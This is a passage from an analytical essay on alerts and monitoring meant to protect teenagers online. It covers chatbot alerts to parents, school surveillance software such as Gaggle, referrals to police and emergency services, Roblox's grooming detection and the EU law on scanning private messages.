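The danger is that alerts will make teenagers tell their parents less. In an invented example, a girl tells her father about ten problems a year, and an app would alert him to two more. If she resents the app and tells him about three fewer, he learns of nine problems instead of twelve. The app might still do more good than harm if the two extra problems were a suicide plan and a blackmailer and the three she kept to herself were quarrels with friends, but not if the extra alerts were about swearing. Alerts limited to grave dangers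 therefore have a much better chance of doing good than alerts about everything that might interest a parent.

### Alerts from chatbots

Chatbot companies have chosen fairly narrow alerts but have been widening them. In September 2025, OpenAI began alerting parents to signs that their teenager might be thinking of self-harm. In July 2026, it added alerts for teenagers who had broken its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). In August, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, and extended the alerts to eating disorders. Only parents who have linked their account to their teenager's receive these alerts.

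Alerts to parents are well suited to eating disorders. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* quotes Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, who supports the alerts because one of the most effective treatments relies on the family. A therapist coaches parents to help their child regain weight, which they can't start doing until they know about the illness. She acknowledges that some parents are unhelpful or part of the problem.

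OpenAI told Engadget that it aims to notify parents within an hour, including the time its staff take to review the flag. That would be a large improvement on the alerts that Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates technology for families, tested in November 2025. Some never came, and the others took from 24 to more than 48 hours, which is far too long if a teenager intends to die by suicide that night.

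Meta introduced similar alerts in July 2026 for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and planned to extend them to supervising parents worldwide by the end of the year. Its software scans for references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and each alert includes expert advice on how to start a conversation with the teenager.

Meta alerts parents in doubtful cases, even after its staff have read the chat. This is easier to defend for suicide than for most other dangers, because missing a real case can be fatal. But it means human review removes fewer false alarms than it could, and some parents will confront a teenager who was joking or asking about a novel. A company that alerts parents in doubtful cases should tell them how unsure it is, because "We couldn't tell whether your son was serious" encourages a much calmer conversation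 than "your son may be suicidal".

The latest independent test suggests that OpenAI has the opposite problem. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which Common Sense Media's research arm published in October 2026, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" after trying more than 4,000 prompts. Testers set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked them to parent accounts, and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. According to Fried (2026), *Not safe for kids*, no parent account received an alert, although some of the conversations lasted up to an hour. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. The Institute inferred that the system responds to an account's history rather than to the seriousness of each message.

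OpenAI disputes this, and told Fried that much of the testing took place before the accounts finished linking, which can take several hours. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most of the tests "may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were active, which would make the findings inaccurate.

OpenAI's explanation fits the results about as well as the Institute's. The accounts that produced alerts were weeks old, so they had both a long history of sensitive conversations and plenty of time to finish linking. To tell the two explanations apart, testers could link new accounts, leave them unused for a week and then have one explicit conversation on each. If alerts arrived, OpenAI would be right about the delay; otherwise, the delay could not explain the missing alerts.

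Chance is a much less likely explanation. Even if only one explicit conversation in five set off an alert, the probability of getting none from 13 accounts would be 0.8^13, or about 5.5%, assuming the accounts were independent. Common Sense Media also has no obvious financial reason to be harsh, since it receives money from OpenAI. OpenAI's 2025 announcement of the alerts included a friendly quotation from a Common Sense Media director.

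OpenAI's reply, even if correct, is only partly reassuring. Parents may well link accounts the evening they become worried, and they need to know that the alerts aren't working yet. A clear message that monitoring will start in a few hours would cost the company almost nothing. Without it, parents may watch their child less closely than they would if they had no alerts.

Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, thinks OpenAI should have tried the alerts on a smaller group first. He told Engadget that the company should test whether they lead to better outcomes for the teenager, not just whether they flag the right conversations. These are separate questions, because a system could detect every suicidal teenager and still do harm if enough parents responded by shouting.

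### When the parent is the danger

All these systems rely on parents to help, and most parents will try. But some parents are the cause of the teenager's distress. In a 2021 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 11% of high-school students said that a parent or another adult at home had physically abused them during the pandemic. The pandemic was an unusual time, and the figure includes adults other than parents, but it is too high to treat violent homes as rare.

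Even a correct alert can endanger a teenager if it goes to the wrong adult. Suppose a 14-year-old boy tells a chatbot that he wants to die because his stepfather beats him. The software correctly flags a risk of suicide, and a reviewer correctly judges it to be serious. Alerting his mother may save him if she didn't know, but if the alert goes to his stepfather, a violent man will learn that the boy has begun to talk about him.

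A reviewer might prevent this by reading more of the boy's private conversation, enough to notice the stepfather's beatings, but that fails if the boy mentioned them last month or never mentioned them. Abuse is even harder to notice in messages between friends, where one teenager may write only "he did it again".

Teenagers can refuse to link their OpenAI account to a parent's, but this does little to protect them from an abusive parent who insists. Hidden monitoring apps offer no protection, and they let a violent or controlling adult find out whom the teenager has asked for help. Sammy's Law would limit what the software company could pass on, but the parent could still be the one who receives it.

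One provision of the bill could help here by letting the software company tell anyone reasonably able to prevent a serious and imminent threat, not only a parent. Gardner and Inserra want to allow such disclosures only to a parent or guardian, because they fear that companies would report too many children to the police. Their fear is reasonable, but their change would still let the company alert the boy's stepfather and not his aunt. It would be better to keep the provision and limit when companies may go to the police.

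Many more parents would not be violent but would punish their child for what they learned. Public Knowledge warns that an alert during a crisis may lead to forced disclosure, punishment or closer surveillance, and that LGBTQ+ teenagers with hostile families could lose support they can't find at home. In a 2023 survey by the Trevor Project, an American suicide prevention charity, only 38% of LGBTQ people aged 13 to 24 described their home as affirming. The respondents were volunteers, so they may not be representative, and a home that isn't affirming isn't necessarily dangerous. Still, many of these young people would have good reason to fear an alert that revealed their sexuality.

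Punishment also does harm in ordinary families. If Dana's father takes away her phone for a month over something Kit did, she loses contact with her friends. She also learns that she gets punished when an adult finds out about a danger. The next time a man asks her for a picture, she may use a friend's phone so that her father's software can't alert him.

These risks don't justify withholding alerts from all parents. Adam Raine's parents would have wanted to help him, and a rule written for the worst parents would have prevented them from being alerted too. But not every parent is a safe adult to contact. A system could ask teenagers, when they set up the account, which adult to contact in an emergency. Some would name a parent, and if others didn't, the company would know that alerting their parents might be unsafe.

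### When no parent is watching

An alert can also fail because nobody receives it. Golin told Engadget that the overwhelming majority of parents don't use oversight tools, partly because companies make these tools hard to find. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022. Use has probably grown since then, but alerts that require a parent to sign up will mostly cover teenagers whose parents already pay attention.

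Other teenagers avoid the alerts by registering as adults. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered some test accounts this way and then told ChatGPT that the user was 13. The chatbot acknowledged the age, but the accounts never switched to the teenage version, even after many days. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately waits for several signs of age, which may take up to two weeks, and applies some extra protections in the meantime. Even if the system correctly identified a teenager, it would not send an alert, because no parent would be linked to the account. When Engadget asked what OpenAI does if it flags an eating disorder on an unlinked account, the company did not make clear whether it would do anything.

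Teenagers in foster care are among those who most need a reliable adult. Karla Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues interviewed 29 foster parents of 42 teenagers for *Risk vs. Restriction* (2019). The foster parents said that more than half of the teenagers had met dangerous people online, which in some cases led to rape or sex trafficking. They often didn't know how to keep the teenagers safe while letting them use the internet, and many banned it. Many already knew that something was wrong, and they needed help with what to do about it more than they needed more alerts.

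One alternative is to involve other relatives as well as parents. Akter and colleagues describe an app called CO-oPS, in which relatives can review one another's apps and privacy settings, but not their messages. In a laboratory study of 19 pairs of parents and teenagers, both groups liked the idea of including trusted grandparents, siblings and cousins. However, some teenagers feared that strict relatives would add restrictions of their own, and parents feared that relatives would blame them. Although the app gave teenagers and parents the same powers, the teenagers had little interest in checking their parents' phones, so the arrangement wasn't equal in practice.

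A trial with suicidal teenagers more directly supports letting them choose the adult. Cheryl King and colleagues studied 448 Americans aged 13 to 17 who had been hospitalized after suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. Half received only the usual treatment. The others also nominated up to four adults they trusted, with their parents' approval, and staff taught those adults how to support them. By 11 to 14 years after the trial, 13 of the teenagers in the first group had died, compared with two in the second, according to a follow-up published in 2019.

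The deaths were few and had various causes, and the researchers had not designed the trial to measure them, so the true effect may be much smaller. Staff also called the chosen adults regularly for about three months to help them, whereas a parent who opens an alert from a chatbot company usually gets only some written advice.

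## What happens when schools, social workers and police are alerted?

A parent who gets an alert may not know what to say. Schools employ counsellors who know how to talk to a distressed teenager and who can help when the parents are part of the problem. But schools can also suspend the teenager or call the police, and sometimes the law gives them little choice.

### What the software reads, and who answers at night

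Monitoring is routine in American schools. *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity* cites a survey in which nearly 90% of teachers said their school had tracked students' activity in 2021–22, although that figure includes staff viewing students' screens remotely. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), a Seattle Times and Associated Press investigation, reports that Gaggle's monitoring software alone covers about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 districts.

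*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell monitoring to schools. Twelve said they monitor students around the clock, wherever they are. Thirteen covered school-issued devices, and five also covered some activity on students' own computers and phones. The researchers point out that students whose only computer comes from the school probably face the most monitoring.

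Only six of the 14 companies mentioned on their websites that people check the software's flags. The researchers counted Gaggle among the other eight, although it does employ reviewers, so a company's website is evidently an unreliable guide to what it does.

Ten of the companies send alerts outside school hours to staff the school has chosen in advance, so a counsellor may receive one on her phone at home at night. If danger seems imminent, Gaggle phones these contacts before it resorts to the police. To save time, Gaggle lets anyone with the link open its screenshots without a password for 72 hours.

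There used to be no such time limit. Bryan and Lurye discovered this when the school district of Vancouver, Washington, answered a public records request and accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 documents with students' names still on them. The documents included poems, college essays and role-play with chatbots.

### The case for telling a school

An anonymous Vancouver counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that three or four alerts arrive each month, and that the district contacts parents immediately in about half the cases. Often the family had no idea anything was wrong. Chele Pierce, another counsellor in the district, values even the less serious alerts because they lead her to students she might not have met.

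Near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a trafficking victim wrote messages on a monitored account, knowing that staff would read them. Susan Enfield, the district's former superintendent, saw this as the student's way of asking for help. Critics of monitoring tend to overlook this use. Teenagers who can't safely be seen talking to an adult can still reach one by writing on a monitored account, but only if they know it is monitored.

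The software is also cheap. Vancouver agreed to pay $328,036 for three school years, about the cost of one more counsellor. That is roughly $5 a year for each of its about 22,000 students, and one counsellor could not look out for them all. But someone has to answer the alerts. Benjamin Boudreaux, who studied these programs at the research organisation RAND, told the reporters that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in schools without enough counsellors.

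Alerts also won't help much if a school ignores what people tell it. Schools in Owasso, Oklahoma, received almost 1,000 Gaggle alerts in 2023–24, including 168 for harassment. In 2024 Nex Benedict, a nonbinary student there, died by suicide after relentless bullying. A federal investigation later found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to reports of sexual harassment that some families had made directly to the school.

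Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, thinks that school computers are the wrong place for private self-exploration and that a school could be liable if it missed a threat. His first point is reasonable if a teenager has her own phone, but much less so if she doesn't, or if her school refuses to let her bring her own laptop, as happened to Tim Reiland's daughter in Owasso.

### Does monitoring prevent suicide?

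Nobody knows what happens after these alerts. In 2021 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, found no independent evidence that school monitoring software could accurately identify suicidal students (Herold, 2021, *Privacy Group Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk*). Two years later, RAND's *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. According to K-12 Dive's summary of the report, monitoring is one potentially useful way for schools to prevent suicide, but schools should consult their communities and tell families about it. In 2025, O'Daffer and colleagues still found almost no research on whether monitoring works.

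An earlier study, *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, used data from the free software that Bark supplies to schools. It compared students who had set off a severe alert about suicide or self-harm with similar students who had not. The first group had more often set off earlier flags for things such as bullying, drugs and depression. These flags predicted another alert from the same software, not a suicide attempt recorded by a hospital, and a school may still fail to prevent a crisis it can predict.

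Officials in Owasso told Bryan and Lurye that they don't measure the software's effectiveness but believe it has saved lives. They may be right, but no single district could find out by counting deaths. Roughly 10 in every 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year. At that rate, a district with 10,000 teenagers of that age would average one suicide a year and have about a 13.5% chance of going two years without any, even if its software did nothing.

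To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in suicides, a trial would need to follow more than 6 million teenagers for a year, with about 630 deaths across the monitored and unmonitored groups. A trial that counted hospital visits for suicide attempts could be far smaller, because these are much more common than deaths. Companies that already monitor millions of students could help set up a trial, and districts could ask for one before renewing their contracts.

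### What schools find when they look

The best public figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas. In the Associated Press report *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) analysed records of more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle sent to the district in ten months. School officials had judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. Gaggle flagged one student, Natasha Torkzaban, for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also flagged pictures from a photography class for nudity, and the school called students to the principal's office before they could use their own copies to show that the pictures contained no nudity.

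Even after Gaggle's human review, only about one alert in three was worth the school's attention, as one would expect when software looks for rare events. Officials say the software also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If so, many people would accept hundreds of pointless alerts in exchange, provided that each led to nothing worse than a short conversation with a student.

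Student journalists in Lawrence found that the software also failed to detect test messages about self-harm, according to Smith in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*.

Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, about 10% of the district's enrolment, between October 2023 and October 2024. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four students. One possible reason is that arts students write more fiction, which often includes violence and despair. They may also be unhappier than other students. One student there, Bryn Foster, had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene. She told the reporters she was glad the school was being careful, but that "it can be a bit much."

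Monitoring that reaches one student in ten each year regularly gives school staff information about ordinary teenagers, not just the few in grave danger. Its effect depends on what staff do with that information.

### How a flag becomes a punishment

In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she is not. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote that on Thursday they would kill all the Mexicans. The friends were using a chat function tied to their school email, which Gaggle monitored. Police arrested her that same morning.

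Her parents later sued the school system. According to their lawsuit, as Lurye reports it, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. She spent the night in a cell, and later told her mother, "I thought you hated me." A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, made her undergo a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

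Her message was racist and stupid, and any teacher who had overheard it should have said something, so the software had some reason to flag it. The response was wrong, though. Patterson said he wished the school had treated it as a "teachable moment", and he was right. But his company sells alerts to schools in Tennessee, where a 2023 law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to law enforcement immediately. Her message didn't mention a school, but a principal who has to decide within minutes has good reason to call the police anyway. The girl suffers if he reports a joke, but children may die and he may lose his job if he ignores a real threat.

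Zero-tolerance rules like this one require the same response whatever the context. They did less damage when adults learned of a threat only if someone who heard it was worried enough to report it. Suppose students at one school type 100 violent jokes and one real threat a year (invented figures). If people report the threat and two of the jokes, the police deal with three cases. If software flags the threat and 80 of the jokes, and the school must report them all, the police deal with 81 cases, and the rule applies to dozens of teenagers whose friends knew they were joking.

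The software can catch messages that nobody receives. The law firm AALRR, which advises school districts, describes a lawsuit from Marana, Arizona, over a student's draft email to a teacher, in which he said he would shoot up the school unless he got a better grade. His parents say he was joking and deleted the draft without sending it. Gaggle alerted the district, the principal contacted his mother within an hour, and the district suspended him for ten days. A deleted draft could reveal a real plan, so the school was right to ask about it. But it is hard to see what a ten-day suspension achieved once the principal had learned that the boy was with his mother and had threatened nobody.

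Mandatory reporting is different because it usually exists to protect the teenager. American states require teachers, counsellors, social workers and others to report suspected child abuse to the authorities. For a boy whose stepfather beats him, a report can be much safer than an alert to his parents, because it goes to child protection services or the police instead of his home.

However, a teenager who knows about mandated reporting can normally choose whether to confide in someone who has to report. Monitoring takes away that choice, because what she writes to a friend may reach someone who must. In Vancouver, a student answered an online survey whose creator had written, "I am not a mandated reporter, please tell me the whole truth." The student described racist bullying and slurs against transgender people, and the software passed the answer to school staff, who generally are mandated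 reporters.

Florida's Baker Act lets the authorities detain people, including suicidal teenagers, for an involuntary mental health examination if they seem to be a danger to themselves or others. In Polk County, which has more than 100,000 students, officers told public meetings that the school safety program had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, leading to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Lawrence, a much smaller district, received more than twice as many alerts in ten months, so Polk County's program may have received only the most serious ones.

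Some of those 72 cases may have involved a student who would otherwise have died, and the figures can't show how many. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember the examination as traumatic and damaging. A girl who was detained in a hospital after writing to a friend that she wanted to die may not write it to anyone next time.

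These cases occur in more than a few districts. *Hidden Harms* (2022), a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, found that 78% of teachers whose schools used monitoring knew of students whom the software had flagged for disciplinary violations, and 44% knew of a student whom the police had contacted because of it. Because these are shares of teachers, 80 teachers at a large school could all be reporting the same police visit, so the 44% doesn't measure how often a flag leads to police contact. It still suggests that police involvement is a normal part of how schools use the software, although companies describe it as a last resort.

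### Outing

Among the Vancouver students whose documents the reporters saw, the software may have outed at least six to school officials after they wrote about being gay or transgender or about gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate described to the school board how one of Gaggle's self-harm alerts had outed a student to an unsupportive family. Most staff had found the software helpful when the district tried it out, but the board voted in 2023 to stop using it because board members didn't think the benefits justified the risk of outing students or damaging their trust in adults.

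In the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. One outing can produce many such answers, since a whole group of friends may know about it. But the harm also spreads to those friends, who learn that the software can do the same to them.

Bias is part of the cause, since some software treats any mention of homosexuality as sexual. RAND researchers writing in TIME mention reports that software disproportionately flags LGBTQ+ students' internet searches. But better software wouldn't solve the whole problem. LGBTQ+ teenagers are more likely than others to be depressed or suicidal, so even a perfect detector of suicide risk would flag them more often, and what they wrote would often reveal why they were unhappy. The Durham alert was about self-harm, and it may well have been correct.

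Schools can change how much they pass on to families. A counsellor who rings a family can say that their child may be in danger and needs company tonight, without saying why or reading out the message. The child can then decide what else to tell them. For this to work, the school needs a policy before the alert arrives, because a worried counsellor calling late at night will probably tell the parents everything she knows.

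### The students who sued

Lawrence became a test of whether school monitoring is legal when nine current and former students, several of them journalists on school newspapers, sued the district in August 2025. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025) reports their claims that Gaggle removed students' artwork and photographs without warning, and that administrators made one student describe every image in her portfolio. They also say Gaggle frequently intercepted messages in which students asked teachers, counsellors or parents for help with their mental health. If that is true, the software delayed the disclosures that schools should most want students to make.

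The students rely on the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution. The First Amendment protects free speech, and they argue that the district could see and block their journalism before publication. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), the Supreme Court let schools search a student without a warrant, but normally only with reasonable grounds to suspect that particular student. Schools that scan everyone's files with software do so without such grounds. But the Court later allowed schools to test athletes for drugs without suspecting any of them, and the district could cite that ruling. The district denies violating anyone's rights.

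In autumn 2025 the school district asked the judge to dismiss many of the claims, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle. It did not mention that it had replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods. The school board had not voted on the change, which the superintendent said would save about $35,000 that year. Students can't opt out of the monitoring, according to The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit* (2025).

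Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected the district's argument in April 2026. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* quotes her finding that, apart from changing vendors, the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior." She removed the school board and two administrators from the case. She also dismissed graduates' requests for a court order because the district no longer monitors them. The constitutional claims against the district continue.

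She also ruled that the district had broken the state's open records law by failing to answer student journalists who had asked about the switch. In June she found that the district had not acted in good faith and called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*. The newspaper's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026) reports that in July she ordered the district to pay $112,425 in legal fees and $1,055 in costs. That is more than twice what the district had agreed to pay Gaggle for the 2024–25 school year.

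The award is a penalty for the district's secrecy and doesn't settle whether the monitoring is legal. Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that a jury trial is due in January 2027.

The district says it needs such software to comply with laws including the Children's Internet Protection Act. Lightspeed, another vendor, told Teen Vogue that the Act requires monitoring, in a reply published on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website. The Act does require schools that receive certain federal subsidies to filter the internet and monitor what minors do online, but it states that it doesn't require anyone to track an identifiable user's internet use. A teacher can monitor students in this sense by walking round a classroom, so the Act doesn't oblige a district to scan their private messages at night.

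### What social workers wanted instead

People who work with vulnerable teenagers have asked for something quite different from what schools buy. Vanderbilt University's *Service providers charged with keeping kids safe are cautious but see value* describes interviews by Pamela Wisniewski's team with 37 American social service providers, including caseworkers, therapists, teachers, juvenile justice officers and police. The providers saw some value in detection because they mostly learn about online danger when a young person tells them, and otherwise often hear of it only after a formal investigation has begun.

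But they wanted it to help them start conversations. Xavier Caddle, one of the researchers, said they wanted a hint that would let them ask, "Did something happen at school today?" They showed little interest in software that censors teenagers or alerts the authorities, and worried about damaging trust that had taken them a long time to build. If a caseworker opens by quoting a private message, the teenager may explain it but may not tell her about anything else for months.

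Providers in the justice system needed information to support investigations, while therapists wanted assessments they could compare with their own. An investigator checking whether Kit has approached other girls needs his messages and their dates, but a counsellor checking whether Dana is all right needs much less. If software sends both of them the same alert, the counsellor will get too much information or the investigator too little.

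A newer study, *A System of Care, Not Control* (Olesk, Oguine and colleagues, 2026), had similar findings. It was based on a workshop with ten guardians ad litem, whom American courts appoint to represent the interests of abused or neglected children. The guardians accepted that these children need some oversight online, but they wanted tools that build trust, support therapy and help the adults in a child's life coordinate. One workshop with ten people is weak evidence, and the researchers began it by presenting research on online safety, which may have influenced what the guardians proposed.

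Many of these professionals are mandated reporters, so they can't always take the gentle approach of treating a flag as a mere hint. If the software flags sexual messages to a girl from her uncle, the caseworker has to report them, even if she would rather talk to the girl first. She can still tell the girl that she has to make a report, explain what will happen and ask what would make it easier. That chance is lost if a police officer arrives at the girl's school without warning.

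Software could check with students before it alerts school staff. Alongside, a wellness chatbot used in schools, scans what students write to it for signs of self-harm, violence or abuse. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes how it responds to a possible danger. The chatbot first asks the student whether it has understood correctly. If the student confirms a severe problem, it directs them to a crisis line, helps them write a safety plan and notifies school staff. If the student says no, a clinician at the company reviews the chat within 24 hours to make sure.

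Asking the student first would have cleared up many of the Lawrence false alarms in seconds, because a student could have said that the essay was homework. It isn't always safe, since a student who intends to die that night may deny it, and a review the next day would come too late. For the most urgent messages, a person should check straight away, whatever the student answers. But most of the alerts schools receive are far less urgent, and schools would lose very little by asking the student first.

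## What happens when the company running the service steps in?

Parents and schools can only help the teenagers they are responsible for. If Dana's father makes her stop talking to Kit, Kit can write to another girl the same evening. The company that runs the game can look at all of Kit's conversations and remove him. It can also report him to the authorities, and if a teenager seems suicidal, it can call the emergency services. The same kind of software can lead to any of these responses, but the risks to the teenager are very different.

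### Acting on the suspected adult

If the company bans Kit, nobody Dana knows has to find out what she wrote to him. She loses some privacy because an analyst reads part of the conversation, but the analyst is a stranger who can't take away her phone or treat her differently at school. A girl who fears her parents' reaction may prefer this to any other kind of adult help.

Roblox's Sentinel, which looks for a pattern of risky messages over time, is the best-documented example. Roblox says Sentinel helped staff send about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to NCMEC in the first half of 2025. It accounted for 35% of the cases the company detected, and in many of them it acted before anyone could complain. By April 2026, according to S&P Global, the company was crediting its algorithms with 75% of its reports to NCMEC. This later figure seems to cover all of Roblox's detection software,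 not only Sentinel, so it isn't necessarily an improvement.

These figures cover only Sentinel's successes, so we can't tell from them how many flags the analysts rejected or how many groomers the software missed. The 1,200 reports come to fewer than seven a day on a service with over 111 million daily users, so either grooming on Roblox is very rare or Sentinel misses a lot of it. Roblox also had a reason to present Sentinel well, because it was facing lawsuits accusing it of failing to protect children, according to The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025).

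A company can also stop adults from reaching teenagers in the first place. Roblox's *Building a Safer Digital Future* (2026) says users must now pass an age check before they can chat. By default, each age group can chat only with its own group and the groups directly above and below, according to 01net's *Roblox’s Facial Age Estimation process protects user privacy*. A man in his thirties would be several groups away from Dana, so Kit would have to pass as a teenager to write to her.

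This protects Dana without anyone reading her messages. But every user has to submit to a check to keep out a few, and those who don't can't chat. Outlook Respawn reported in August 2026 that 60% of Roblox's users under 18 had completed the check, and that the company admitted the checks had reduced communication at first. Some of the lost conversations were surely harmless and between friends. The checks also do nothing about offenders of the teenager's own age, and Roblox has acknowledged to Ofcom, the British regulator, that people can use someone else's account.

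A company could first stop a suspected adult from messaging teenagers he doesn't know, and then have an analyst check the flag. If the flag is wrong, he has lost the ability to message those teenagers for a day or two. That harm is small enough that the company could reasonably do this even if most of its flags were false alarms. Banning an innocent person is a serious mistake, so the company should be much surer before it closes an account, especially one that may belong to a 14-year-old boy who was rude to a girl in his class.

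But if the company removes Kit without telling Dana, she may think he is ill or has lost interest. If he then writes from a new account and says the company banned him by mistake, she may believe him. The company should therefore at least tell her that it removed him for safety reasons.

### Reports to the authorities

A police investigation may protect children everywhere, not only on the service that issues a ban. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual exploitation to NCMEC, which makes the reports available to the police. Eight companies sent over 17 million reports, according to The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into 8 tech giants*. The Senate Judiciary Committee says Meta alone sent nearly 11 million in 2025.

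Many of these reports were useless. In a letter quoted by Capitol Releases, NCMEC told Senator Charles Grassley that millions lacked basic information. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Amazon AI Services sent more than a million that included no location or suspect, and that the police could act on none of them. It isn't surprising that companies send too many reports with too little information, since they can face a large fine for failing to report known abuse, while even an empty report fulfills their duty and adds to a total they can boast about.

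NCMEC had a different complaint about Roblox, which was that some of its reports listed several children's accounts without making clear which child was the victim. An officer who can't tell the victim from the other children may question the wrong one. In its reply to Grassley, Roblox (2026) denied that its reports had significant problems, but accepted that too much information without context could distract the police. It had begun to include technical details that help investigators trace an internet connection, and was considering moving background material into a separate attachment. NCMEC later told Grassley that all the companies had significantly improved their reports, according to a second release from the Senate Judiciary Committee.

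NCMEC also found that the public reported more cases of sadistic online exploitation on Roblox than Roblox did. In these cases, offenders typically coerce children into hurting themselves or others. Roblox replied that NCMEC had given it only totals, so it couldn't look into individual cases. It added that an offender may only use Roblox to suggest moving to another app, which breaks its rules but which it probably wouldn't report. If Kit asks Dana to continue on WhatsApp, Roblox may have only three weeks of friendly chat, and the threats would be sent over WhatsApp, which can't read them.

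One answer is for companies to share warnings about suspected offenders. Roblox says it was a founding member of Lantern, an industry project that does this. Sharing could stop Kit from starting again on the next service, but an innocent person could also lose several accounts instead of one because of a mistake.

### Calling the emergency services

When a teenager seems suicidal, there may be no offender to ban, but the company can alert the emergency services. Meta says it made over 19,000 such referrals in 2025 after finding posts that suggested a credible risk of suicide. The figure covers users of all ages worldwide, and Meta doesn't give a separate one for teenagers. Meta's *Suicide prevention* describes software that ranks posts by urgency for reviewers, who can then contact the emergency services. The company is now building a way to do the same for conversations with its chatbot.

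Meta says the referrals help responders carry out wellness checks, in which an officer or medic visits someone to see whether they are safe. It doesn't report the outcomes, so nobody outside the company can tell how many people were in danger, had already got help, or ended up in hospital against their will. Any estimate of how many deaths the referrals prevent is therefore a guess. If one referral in 100 prevented a death, Meta would have saved about 190 lives in a year, which would justify a great many needless visits.

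*AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* says that suicide-alert technologies appear in some cases to have led police to detain people for psychiatric treatment they didn't want. It also describes how, in 2018, a Facebook employee in Texas alerted police in the Indian state of Maharashtra to a 21-year-old man's suicide note. An employee that far away can't know how the local police treat suicidal people, and attempting suicide is still a crime in some countries.

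A wellness check on a teenager who lives at home also alerts her parents, since one of them will probably open the door. This is a more dramatic way for them to find out than a message from the company, and the neighbours find out too. That is acceptable if she may die that night, but it is a poor response to a sad post that a reviewer finds hard to interpret.

Meta may also be calling for help too rarely. According to The Washington Times, NCMEC faulted the company for failing to act when chat logs showed children contemplating suicide. To find out which mistake is more common, Meta could ask a sample of police forces what they found, and ask users a few weeks later whether the visit had helped. With 19,000 cases a year, a sample of one in 20 would cover almost 1,000.

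### The European dispute over scanning

A company can do most of this only if it is legally allowed to read the messages, and the European Union has spent more than four years debating whether to allow that. EU law protects the confidentiality of private messages, and since December 2020 that protection has covered messaging apps and webmail. A temporary exemption let companies voluntarily keep scanning for child sexual abuse while the EU negotiated a permanent law.

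The exemption was due to end on 3 April 2026. According to a Council of the EU briefing for the member states' ambassadors, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the governments wanted to extend the exemption for two years and the Parliament wanted to limit it heavily. Talks failed in March, the Parliament rejected the extension, and the exemption lapsed. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern.

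The EPP Group, the largest party group in the Parliament, said the lapse meant up to 55,000 reports of abuse were missed every day. That figure is hard to believe for Europe alone. The eight companies in Grassley's inquiry sent 17 million reports worldwide, or about 47,000 a day if that total covers one year. The group may have used a figure close to a worldwide total. But even a much smaller loss would matter, because some reports lead the police to a child who is still being abused.

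In July a new temporary law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restored the exemption until 3 April 2028. Scanning remains voluntary and may cover known and new abuse images, as well as grooming. The law excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, and Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) names WhatsApp and Signal among the excluded services.

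The law sets conditions that would improve many of the products American schools and parents buy. A person must confirm a suspicion of grooming, or of a previously unknown image, before the company reports it. Grooming detectors must rely on objective risk factors, such as an age gap and the likely involvement of a child. Companies must tell users about the scanning, handle complaints and publish their error rates every year. Software that scans text must not be able to "deduce the substance of the content", only to detect patterns that suggest abuse. But a detector that distinguishes flattery from friendship surely deduces some of the substance, so it's unclear how much grooming detection this condition allows.

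Once a company has verified a reasoned suspicion of abuse, the law also requires it to report the case to the police or to a child protection organisation, so it can't simply ban Kit and leave Dana alone.

#### What the permanent law would do

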